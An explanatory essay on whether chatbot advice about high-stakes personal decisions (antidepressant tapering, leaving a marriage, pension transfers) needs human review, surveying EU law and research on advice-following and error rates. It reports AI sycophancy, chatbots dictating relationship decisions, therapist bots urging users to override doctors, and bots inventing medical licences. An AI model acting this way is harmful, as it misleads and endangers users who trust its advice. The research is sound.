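# Requiring Human Review of High-Stakes Personal Decisions Made with AI Chatbots

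## What it means to require human review of a personal decision

A human review requirement means that someone other than the user must examine a decision, or a piece of advice, before the advice reaches the user or the user acts on it. Current proposals would apply this requirement to high-stakes personal decisions that people bring to AI chatbots, programs like ChatGPT and Claude that converse in ordinary language. A decision is high-stakes if a bad outcome would be severe or hard to reverse for the user or someone close to them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled a million conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance, some of them about medication doses or credit card debt.

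Three invented users show how different such decisions can be. The patient has taken sertraline, a common antidepressant, for two years, feels well, and asks a chatbot whether he can stop. The wife asks whether she should leave her husband. The saver, a British employee in his fifties, asks whether to move his workplace pension into a fund that a colleague recommends.

### From information to delegation

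A chatbot can give these people general information that applies no matter who asks. For example, stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause dizziness and nausea, and doctors usually lower the dose in steps. A divorce court has certain powers over the family home, and some pension funds charge more than others.

Advice becomes tailored when the answer applies a recommendation to one person's circumstances. The patient mentions that he takes 100 mg and relapsed once before, and the model proposes 50 mg for four weeks. The wife describes a year of quarrels about money, and the model replies that the marriage sounds worth another try. The saver gives his age and balance, and the model suggests moving half. Anthropic made a similar distinction in its study, which counted conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do and excluded requests for objective information or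 general opinions. But the study classified conversations by what people asked, and a rule about advice has to apply to the answer they get. "Should I stop sertraline?" may produce something close to a patient leaflet, while "What are the withdrawal symptoms?" may produce a dosing schedule. Some answers are also hard to classify. Once the patient has given his dose, a remark about how people on 100 mg usually taper is worded generally but has the effect of tailored advice.

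Letting the chatbot settle the decision goes a step further. The wife does this when she types "just tell me, stay or go" and treats the reply as final; the patient and the saver could do the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found some in which the assistant labelled a person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed a decision about the relationship, without directing users back to their own values. A rule for such cases is awkward to draft because the model's words may be identical whether the user weighs them or simply obeys them.

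Finally, the chatbot can carry the decision out. An agent is a chatbot with access to other software, so it can send, buy or cancel things. It might cancel the patient's repeat prescription, submit the saver's fund switch on the pension provider's website, or email the wife's landlord to end the lease. Even without software access, the wife can hand over the act of leaving almost as completely as the saver can hand over his transfer, by copying and pasting messages the chatbot writes. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked for romantic messages word for word, received them with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending, and apparently sent them as written. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI regretted it afterwards and said things like "it wasn't me".

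Delegation means letting the AI decide what to do, or carry it out, instead of using it to think the matter through. This is not always a mistake. Sharma and colleagues see harm in ending up with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgments and actions that depart from one's own values, rather than in deference itself. A saver who decided last month, after reading everything he could find, and now wants an agent to fill in the form is also delegating. A rule that treated every delegation as a warning sign would stop him as well as the people it was meant for.

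### What the second person does, and when

The reviewer might be a licensed professional such as a pharmacist, a trained adviser, or a trusted contact such as a sister. The reviewer's power over the decision matters more than their job title. In a consultation, the user discusses the decision with the reviewer but keeps the final say. The saver can hear an adviser explain why the new fund is riskier and still move the money. Under an approval rule, the saver can move the money only if the adviser agrees. The difference is greatest for the wife, since an approval rule would give another person a veto over whether she leaves her marriage.

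Confirmation is different. Before acting, the agent shows the saver the amount and the name of the fund, and he taps "yes". Product designers sometimes call this keeping a human in the loop. It lets the saver catch an instruction the agent has misread, but not a bad idea that he already accepts and the model's advice supports, because no second person is involved. A law that required only "human approval" of an agent's actions, without specifying whose, could be satisfied by this tap.

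Review can happen before the user sees the advice. A pharmacist reads the draft tapering plan and corrects any wrong dose before the patient sees it. The patient has to wait, though, and pharmacists have to be on duty whenever people ask. The pharmacist also knows only what the patient typed. That limit is worse for the wife, because a counsellor checking the chatbot's reply has the same one-sided account of the marriage that the chatbot had.

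Review can instead come between the advice and the act. The patient gets his plan at once but has to speak to the pharmacist before he cuts the first dose. The pharmacist can ask questions, and may learn about the earlier relapse or another drug he takes. The weakness is that the patient can skip this conversation unless something prevents him from cutting the dose first.

Auditors can also read a sample of conversations afterwards and discover, for example, that the model keeps proposing tapers that are too fast. This helps later patients but not the ones in the sample, so an audit cannot satisfy a human review requirement. It may still be the only way to find out whether the earlier checks are working.

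### Who can carry the duty

A requirement also needs someone to bind. There are four candidates, and each controls a different stretch of the path from question to act.

| Party | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that trains the model | How the model tends to answer, including whether it gives a dose or urges the user to see someone | The products other companies build on the model, and whether a reviewer is available |
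| Deployer: the company that builds a product on the model and offers it to users | The interface, the agent's permissions, any delay, and the hand-over (passing the conversation to a human) | What the user does after closing the app |
| User | Whether to disclose the relevant facts, consult someone and act | The quality of the advice and the cost of a reviewer |
| Gatekeeper: a third party the decision must pass through before it takes effect, such as a pharmacy, bank or court | Whether the act takes effect | Acts that never reach it |

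The developer and the deployer can be one company, as when someone uses Claude in Anthropic's own app. Gatekeepers can delay a decision that has to go through them, so a duty on them would have very different effects in the three cases. The saver cannot move his money without his pension provider. The wife can leave tonight, and if a court ever becomes involved, it will probably be months later, over the divorce. The patient needs a prescriber and a pharmacy to start a drug or raise its dose, but he can stop taking it on his own. A duty on gatekeepers would therefore do very little for him, and the deployer is the last company in a position to intervene.

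### Why existing oversight rules reach few of these cases

A drafter would naturally look first to two well-known European rules on human involvement in automated decisions. Both mainly concern institutions that use software to make decisions about people.

The older one is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016, official text on EUR-Lex). The article gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to process the data), if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A controller relying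 on contract or consent must still give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Decisions under any of these exceptions may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

Article 22 is meant for cases such as an insurer's software refusing to pay for the patient's sertraline without any employee looking at the claim. In the chatbot conversation, the patient himself decides what to do about his tablets. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as processing "carried out without human intervention", but here the user intervenes. Article 22's remedy is a right to have someone at the controller reconsider the controller's decision, but no employee of a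 chatbot company can reconsider the wife's decision to leave.

A lawyer might answer that when people follow advice closely, the advice is the real decision. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The analogy to chatbots seems weak, because the lender was deciding about somebody else, while the patient is deciding about himself.

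Article 22 arguably applies when an AI agent makes the decision. If the saver tells an agent to choose a fund for his pension and move the money, the switch has legal effects that no human chose in any detail. His instruction might well amount to explicit consent, though. He would then have a right to ask for human intervention, but Article 22 would not require anyone to review the switch before the money moves.

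The GDPR also exempts processing by a person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The wife who pastes her husband's messages into a chatbot therefore takes on no duties under the GDPR, though the company running the chatbot still has duties.

Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but its wording may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the package would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April a compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, kept the prohibition. According to the explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the draft clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken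 it. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks on the final text can start once the European Parliament has its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, gives February as the expected date. Neither version would do much for the three users, because the argument over Article 22 is about how freely organisations may automate their own decisions. The saver is also in Britain, where Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes.

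Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The provider, roughly the company that markets the system under its own name, must either build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 does not require this kind of human approval for advice to consumers.

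The Act's term "deployer" can be confusing, because it means whoever uses a system under their own authority, such as a bank running a credit-scoring tool. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is normally a "provider". The wife at her kitchen table would otherwise be the deployer, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the definition excludes personal, non-professional use and that Article 2(10) exempts such users from deployers' obligations. So her conversation has no deployer to appoint an overseer.

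Using a chatbot for advice about one's own marriage or pension would not count as a high-risk use under the EU AI Act. A use can fall into that category in two ways. The first is through Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. The law firm Slaughter and May gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples, and Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* adds education, law enforcement and border control. The second is through Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

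Article 14 also does not apply to anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

The patient's case is the most likely to fall within the Act. An app sold specifically to manage antidepressant doses could be a medical device and, through Annex I, a high-risk system. This depends largely on the purpose the provider declares, and makers of general chatbots tend to disclaim medical purposes. Anthropic, for example, states that Claude "is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care". Even for the specialised app, Article 14 would require the maker to make oversight possible, but the overseer could be the patient.

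## How far people follow chatbot advice and how often it is wrong

European oversight rules cover few conversations like those of the patient, the wife and the saver. How much that matters depends on how often people act on a chatbot's advice and how often it is bad. If people mostly ignored the advice, or if it were nearly always sound, a human review requirement would slow everyone down for little benefit.

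### How many people act on the advice

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people, a sample meant to represent the UK population. Participants picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. Most then discussed the topic for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular chatbot models at the time, while a control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies. The researchers randomly varied the model's instructions, so that some versions stressed safety, some pushed for concrete actions, and some had the participant's personal details. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported what they had done.

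Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group. Part of the higher figure probably reflects how readily people try any suggestion, or tell a researcher they did, since nobody checked.

The analysis found no reliable link between the stakes of a piece of advice and whether people followed it. The researchers had a model rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. People followed advice with high ratings more than 60% of the time. The seriousness of the problem mattered slightly more. Participants followed advice most often on problems of middling severity, and 62% of those who called their problem very severe still followed it. However, most conversations concerned fairly low-stakes issues, and the researchers did not experimentally vary the stakes,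 so these figures are weak evidence about decisions such as ending a marriage.

All participants knew that the advice came from an AI and were told to treat it with caution. The trial had no unwarned group, so it could not measure how much the warning helped, but most people followed the advice anyway. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger in commercial products, which can remember months of conversations.

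All this supports a review rule, because people do not seem to become much more careful when more is at stake. But potentially harmful messages were rare in the trial, which gives opponents of a rule a strong argument. A filter screened every message before participants saw it. The researchers later reviewed the messages it had flagged and judged that 0.09% of all the model's messages, or about one in 1,100, were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. A reviewer reading every conversation would therefore have read about a hundred for each one that contained a potentially harmful message.

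The advice did not make people feel better in any lasting way. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem reported lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies. In each group, between 6% and 8% of participants developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety.

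A well-being questionnaire does not measure whether someone got a correct answer about a rash or a job contract, so a supporter of review cannot use it to conclude that delaying such advice does little harm. The finding that well-being did not fall is also limited, because it describes one short, filtered conversation in a general sample. It does not show what happens over months of intense use by people in distress, which is the situation behind several lawsuits over chatbot harm.

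### Agreement and delegation in real conversations

Unlike the UK trial, which arranged its conversations, Anthropic's study of personal guidance covers conversations that people started themselves, in March and April 2026. The company filtered one million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, the user wanted to know what to do. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

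The company measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. It did not try to count wrong answers, because nobody can tell from a transcript whether, for example, a person was right to leave a partner. An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. By these figures, relationships account for about an eighth of guidance conversations and a third of the sycophantic ones.

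Part of the reason seems to be that people push back more when discussing relationships. Users did so in 21% of these conversations with Claude, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Across all domains, sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. For example, Claude might suggest to the wife that her husband may see the quarrels differently, then give way when she replies with ten more incidents. Her account may be entirely accurate, so the sycophancy rate indicates how often the model's agreement is uninformative, not how often it is wrong.

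These rates also change from one model to the next. Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to build training scenarios for its next models, then tested those models by having them continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already been sycophantic, which makes it harder to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement, because much else changes between models. The 25% came from ordinary conversations, so it cannot simply be halved based on this deliberately hard test. Still, a rule justified by a sycophancy rate from spring 2026 would need regular re-examination.

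Some users told Claude that they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, but Anthropic does not say how many. In 22% of conversations, people mentioned having looked for support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. Others may have done so without mentioning it. The number of users who have nobody else to ask is therefore unknown, and a compulsory consultation would be hardest to arrange for them.

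A chatbot's agreement does more damage when the user has stopped judging its answers. Sharma and colleagues tried to measure this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The wife's case could involve all of these. Claude might confirm, from her account alone, that her husband is secretly planning to leave (reality distortion potential). It might tell her that a good person would not put up with him, and she might accept that judgment as her own (value judgment distortion potential). Or it might write the message that ends the marriage, and she might send it unchanged (action distortion potential).

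Severe potential for harm was rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, it appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these, as did about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness and less than 1% of those on software development. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

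The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, as distinct from potential harm. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018%, signs of an action the user later disowned. They think these figures are probably minimums, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. They also analyzed each conversation in isolation and relied on automatic classifiers that sometimes made mistakes.

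User ratings suggest that the market may not fix this problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted and the transcript contained signs of regret. This group included the users mentioned earlier who disowned messages the AI had written, some of whom had been blocked or rejected by the recipient. But users who had acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations above average, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that looked only at satisfaction scores would miss the problem, and a review rule that relied on user complaints would miss these users.

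Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training pushes chatbots toward disempowering replies. Developers often train a chatbot with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers by how much people are likely to favour them. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, picking the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

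### Errors in health advice

Health advice is easier to score, because doctors can agree on the right answer beforehand. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford-run trial published in *Nature Medicine*, compared models working alone with people using the same models. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

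When the models received the full scenario without a human user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group, who did not have the assigned chatbots, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

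The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out facts the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. Only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and users were not very good at telling which. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

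The missing facts are a reason to have a pharmacist talk to the patient instead of only checking the chatbot's reply. The trial has two weaknesses. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking questions. Participants were also acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill may notice and report more, or may be too frightened to describe their symptoms well.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested a consumer product that OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 short cases, varied each in 16 ways and asked ChatGPT Health to triage them by choosing one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it chose a less urgent level.

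That figure calls for caution because all 64 responses came from four cases describing just two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but missed ones where the danger lay in how the condition was likely to develop. It also recommended a higher level of care than necessary in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases.

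Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the exam format, which made the model answer with a letter and forbade clarifying questions, explained part of the result. They ran the same 60 cases on six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, these models chose too low a level 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in ordinary prose, the rate rose to 50%. But every prose answer counted as an error recommended same-day care, which the graders had to score as the level below the emergency department. Many answers also depended on something the patient was asked to check first.

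An asthmatic who sees a doctor this afternoon may still get care too late, but the risk is much smaller than with a two-day wait. The 52% therefore should not be quoted as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. The later experiment does not show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely either, because the researchers had no access to the product.

One result from the Mount Sinai test is closer to the patient's situation, because he has had depression and could relapse. In one case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health's automatic crisis helpline banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk. Across 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four.

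Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried to measure harm directly in *First, do NOHARM*. Their benchmark, a standard test set, has since grown and now covers 20 general models and 4 specialised clinical tools. It uses 100 cases adapted from questions that family doctors and other generalists sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, experts rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. A model can fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out one the patient needs.

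Following a model's recommendations directly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, did best. In an accompanying trial with 101 doctors, those with AI help did better than those without it but worse than many of the models alone.

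Wu and colleagues also had models review each other's answers. This reduced errors when a strong model had the final say, and models from different companies did better together than a model checking its own work. A drafter could reasonably ask whether such a check would catch some errors more cheaply than a human reviewer, but the test used doctors' questions and written plans, not conversations with the public. The cases covered ten specialties, but not psychiatry. The scoring was also strict, often counting a step as omitted when the answer implied it but did not state it. The harm rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many patients would be hurt.

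These figures aren't directly comparable with the UK trial's 0.09%, because the studies counted different things. The UK trial counted individual messages with harmful content in everyday conversations. Wu and colleagues counted whole cases that had already puzzled a doctor, and most of the faults they found were omissions. A reply can leave out a vital test even if every sentence in it is harmless. For the patient on sertraline, the most worrying mistake may be to give a sensible tapering plan without asking about his earlier relapse. The rate for ordinary patients' questions falls between those in the two studies. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation by physicians that found 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patient questions unsafe.

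### Results on more recent models

Models have changed a good deal since GPT-4o. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through their public websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They asked each question twice, in separate conversations, and respiratory doctors marked the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

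| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety errors | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Too little urgency, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Too little urgency, high-risk questions only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent clinical advice when asked twice | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The best of these models advised too little urgency in one high-risk question out of twelve, and the worst did so in more than one out of five. Real users would probably see fewer errors overall, because the researchers deliberately made a third of the questions high-risk. A drafter who writes a single rule for all chatbots would treat a model with a 3% rate of major safety errors the same as one with a 10% rate. Models also sometimes changed their advice when asked the same question again, so a company's chatbot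 could pass a test and later give a user a different answer.

Results also vary by medical field. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11% accuracy across six models. The models generally recognised cases that needed immediate emergency care, but had more trouble distinguishing cases that needed a routine appointment from those where the patient could watch and wait at home.

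*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that requiring review only when a chatbot reports low confidence would miss serious errors. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 in which they rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was.

Companies have released newer models since these tests, and error rates may well have fallen again, but nothing in the results suggests they have reached zero. Xiao and colleagues conclude that chatbots should not decide on medication changes by themselves.

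### The gap on money

The evidence for the saver's case is much weaker. The UK trial did not offer money as a topic. Anthropic's guidance study included about 4,000 conversations on personal finance but did not check whether the financial advice was correct. The sycophancy grader is still relevant, because one of Anthropic's examples of a sycophantic answer is telling someone that an expensive purchase is "a great investment in yourself". A model that flatters a shopper might also flatter a saver who has already decided that his colleague's fund will do well.

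About 1.2% of business and finance conversations had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, a fairly low rate, according to Anthropic's summary. But the category made up about a quarter of all conversations in the study, which suggests that it includes a lot of ordinary office work. The rate could be much higher among people deciding what to do with their savings. When Sharma and colleagues looked only at conversations in which users handed over decisions or actions, financial matters came up often, though less often than relationships. Some users who had come to believe elaborate falsehoods and acted on them lost money.

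These figures describe how people relate to the chatbot and do not measure how often its financial advice is wrong. The error rates from medicine cannot be used as a substitute. A doctor can say that a certain asthma attack needs an ambulance, but a fund that was a poor choice for the saver may later double, and a sound choice may fall. A fair test would have to judge the advice on what anyone could have known at the time. It would check whether the chatbot stated the charges and tax rules correctly, and whether it asked when the saver plans to retire, what else he owns and whether he could bear a large loss. Failing to ask such questions is an omission, the kind of error that dominated the medical results. A saver has little chance of spotting it, because he does not know what a good adviser would have asked.

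Until someone measures this in detail, a drafter who wants to cover pension transfers has to argue mainly from how large the loss could be and how hard it would be to undo. For medication, the drafter can also cite error rates.

### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot that gives bad advice 5% of the time does more harm than good depends on whether it replaces a careful pharmacist or a less reliable source. None of these studies followed people making real high-stakes decisions and compared their outcomes with those they would have had using the advice available to them without a chatbot.

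The Oxford trial comes closest to comparing chatbots with the advice people would otherwise get, because its control group used their normal sources. Its results were unfavorable to the chatbots, but it used invented illnesses and models from 2024, and it measured people's choices, not their outcomes. The UK trial followed people for weeks, but it compared advice on a personal problem with a chat about hobbies, so it cannot show whether participants would have done better by asking a friend. Wu and colleagues compared the chatbot with doing nothing, which is realistic for someone with no access to care but favors the chatbot far too much if a doctor is available.

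Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the user would have asked instead. The value of a review rule depends on both. If the patient would otherwise have called his pharmacist, the chatbot may have replaced a better conversation, which a required consultation would restore. But if he would otherwise have stopped his tablets all at once, even a mediocre tapering plan is an improvement, and a rule that delays it by a week could leave him worse off.

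A trial could answer much of this. Researchers could randomly assign people who are thinking of stopping an antidepressant to a chatbot alone, a chatbot with a required consultation, or their usual sources, and then track withdrawal symptoms and relapses for a year. A similar trial with savers could track charges, losses and abandoned transfers. The wife's case would be harder to study, because researchers couldn't ethically assign people to advice about leaving a marriage without elaborate safeguards, and she and her husband might disagree even years later about whether the decision had been right.

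## Arguments for and against making people consult a human

Nobody has run trials like these, so anyone who wants to require human review now, as some legislators do, has to argue from partial evidence. California's Senate Bill 903 would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice in mental health treatment (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, would let AI do administrative work and support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*).

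### The case for compulsion

Extending such a rule to medication, relationships and money takes an argument with five premises:

1. Some decisions made on a chatbot's advice do severe harm that is hard to reverse.
2. Users often cannot tell good advice from bad.
3. They tend to act on it anyway.
4. A human reviewer would catch enough of the errors.
5. Milder measures would leave too much of the harm in place.

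The argument needs all five, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Severe harm does happen. Ruani's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a substitute for sodium chloride (table salt), was told to use sodium bromide, and ended up in hospital with bromide poisoning. When his doctors asked the same question, ChatGPT suggested bromide again without warning that it was toxic. Doctors can usually treat bromide poisoning, but a suicide during a relapse of depression is irreversible. Inaction can be irreversible too, which makes a rule harder to draft. If the husband is violent, staying with him may be fatal for the wife, and a rule that required human review only before leaving would delay the safer choice.

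There is also good reason to doubt that users can spot bad advice. In *No license required*, consumer advocates Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five popular "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI, a platform where people create and chat with fictional characters. The chatbots initially discouraged harmful steps such as stopping medication abruptly. Later, two supported the tester in coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and wrote personalised tapering plans. One urged the tester to follow its plan over the doctor's advice. A patient who checked at the start whether the chatbot was careful would have been reassured. Five conversations on one platform are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they show a kind of failure that a user would struggle to notice.

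People often judge an adviser by credentials, which chatbots can invent. A reporter for Spotlight PA, a Pennsylvania news organisation, chose or created doctor characters on five chatbot sites and asked about their qualifications. All five gave a false state medical licence number (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*).

The evidence that people defer to chatbots is more mixed. Most participants in the UK trial said they had followed the advice, but *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that trusting a chatbot does not always change what people do. Participants made a donation decision, with real incentives, after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but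 donations did not differ between the groups. One possible explanation is that people have their own views about charity, whereas the patient has none about how fast to lower a dose. If so, people defer most where they know least, which would strengthen the case for review more in medicine than in marriage.

Sometimes a chatbot mainly makes the user more confident. One young American interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) used its agreement to support his position before confronting someone: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident." He might have confronted the person anyway. In such a case, a human reviewer would be correcting the user's own judgment, which is harder to justify than correcting a chatbot's mistake.

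Almost nothing is known about how many errors a reviewer would catch, though it is sensible to expect some benefit. Adam Lockwood, a psychologist, points out in Find Psychologist's *Should You Ask an AI Chatbot for Personal Advice?* that a good therapist may ask clarifying questions and challenge unhelpful thoughts, which a chatbot may not do well. But consultation helps only if the user acts on the advice. If a pharmacist spotted eight in ten dangerous tapering plans and half the warned patients changed course, consultation would stop only four in ten.

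Finally, supporters of mandatory human review have to show that milder measures would not be enough, and many of the people most worried about chatbots are asking for milder measures. Hengesbach and Winters want safety testing, openness about the results, and a ban on chatbots that falsely claim licences or confidentiality. Ruani wants independent, enforceable safety standards, comparable to crash tests for cars. Lockwood offers advice to users rather than proposing a law. He lists medication and leaving a relationship among the topics that call for special caution, tells people not to rely on AI alone for financial decisions, and suggests asking a chatbot for questions to reflect on instead of an answer.

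Developers can also change how the chatbot itself behaves, which would not need a second person. They can train it to hand the choice back to the user. Sharma and colleagues give examples of such replies, including asking what matters most to the user and declining to be "the one to decide this for you". *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) goes further and proposes making chatbots "digital fiduciaries", with a duty to act in the user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. A fiduciary chatbot could refuse illegal or highly unethical acts but would still give users information that might harm them.

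Supporters of mandatory review can reply that voluntary safeguards have a poor record. Character.AI's terms forbid creators from making chatbots that give medical advice, yet Hengesbach and Winters easily found such chatbots. This shows that an unenforced policy fails, but enforcing it would be milder than requiring every user to consult a pharmacist, and nobody has compared the two remedies. The argument for mandatory review is therefore weakest in its last two premises, about what reviewers would catch and what milder measures would miss.

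### Paternalism and the right to take risks

The patient could accept all five premises and still object to paternalism, on the grounds that the decision is his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, because one believes it will do them good. A soft paternalist would interfere only to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop even someone who clearly meets both conditions.

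In the classic example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill would let a bystander seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the danger is only a possibility, Mill thinks others may warn the man but not stop him, since only he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly. The wife might fall under the last exception an hour after a terrible quarrel, but probably not after a year of thinking about divorce.

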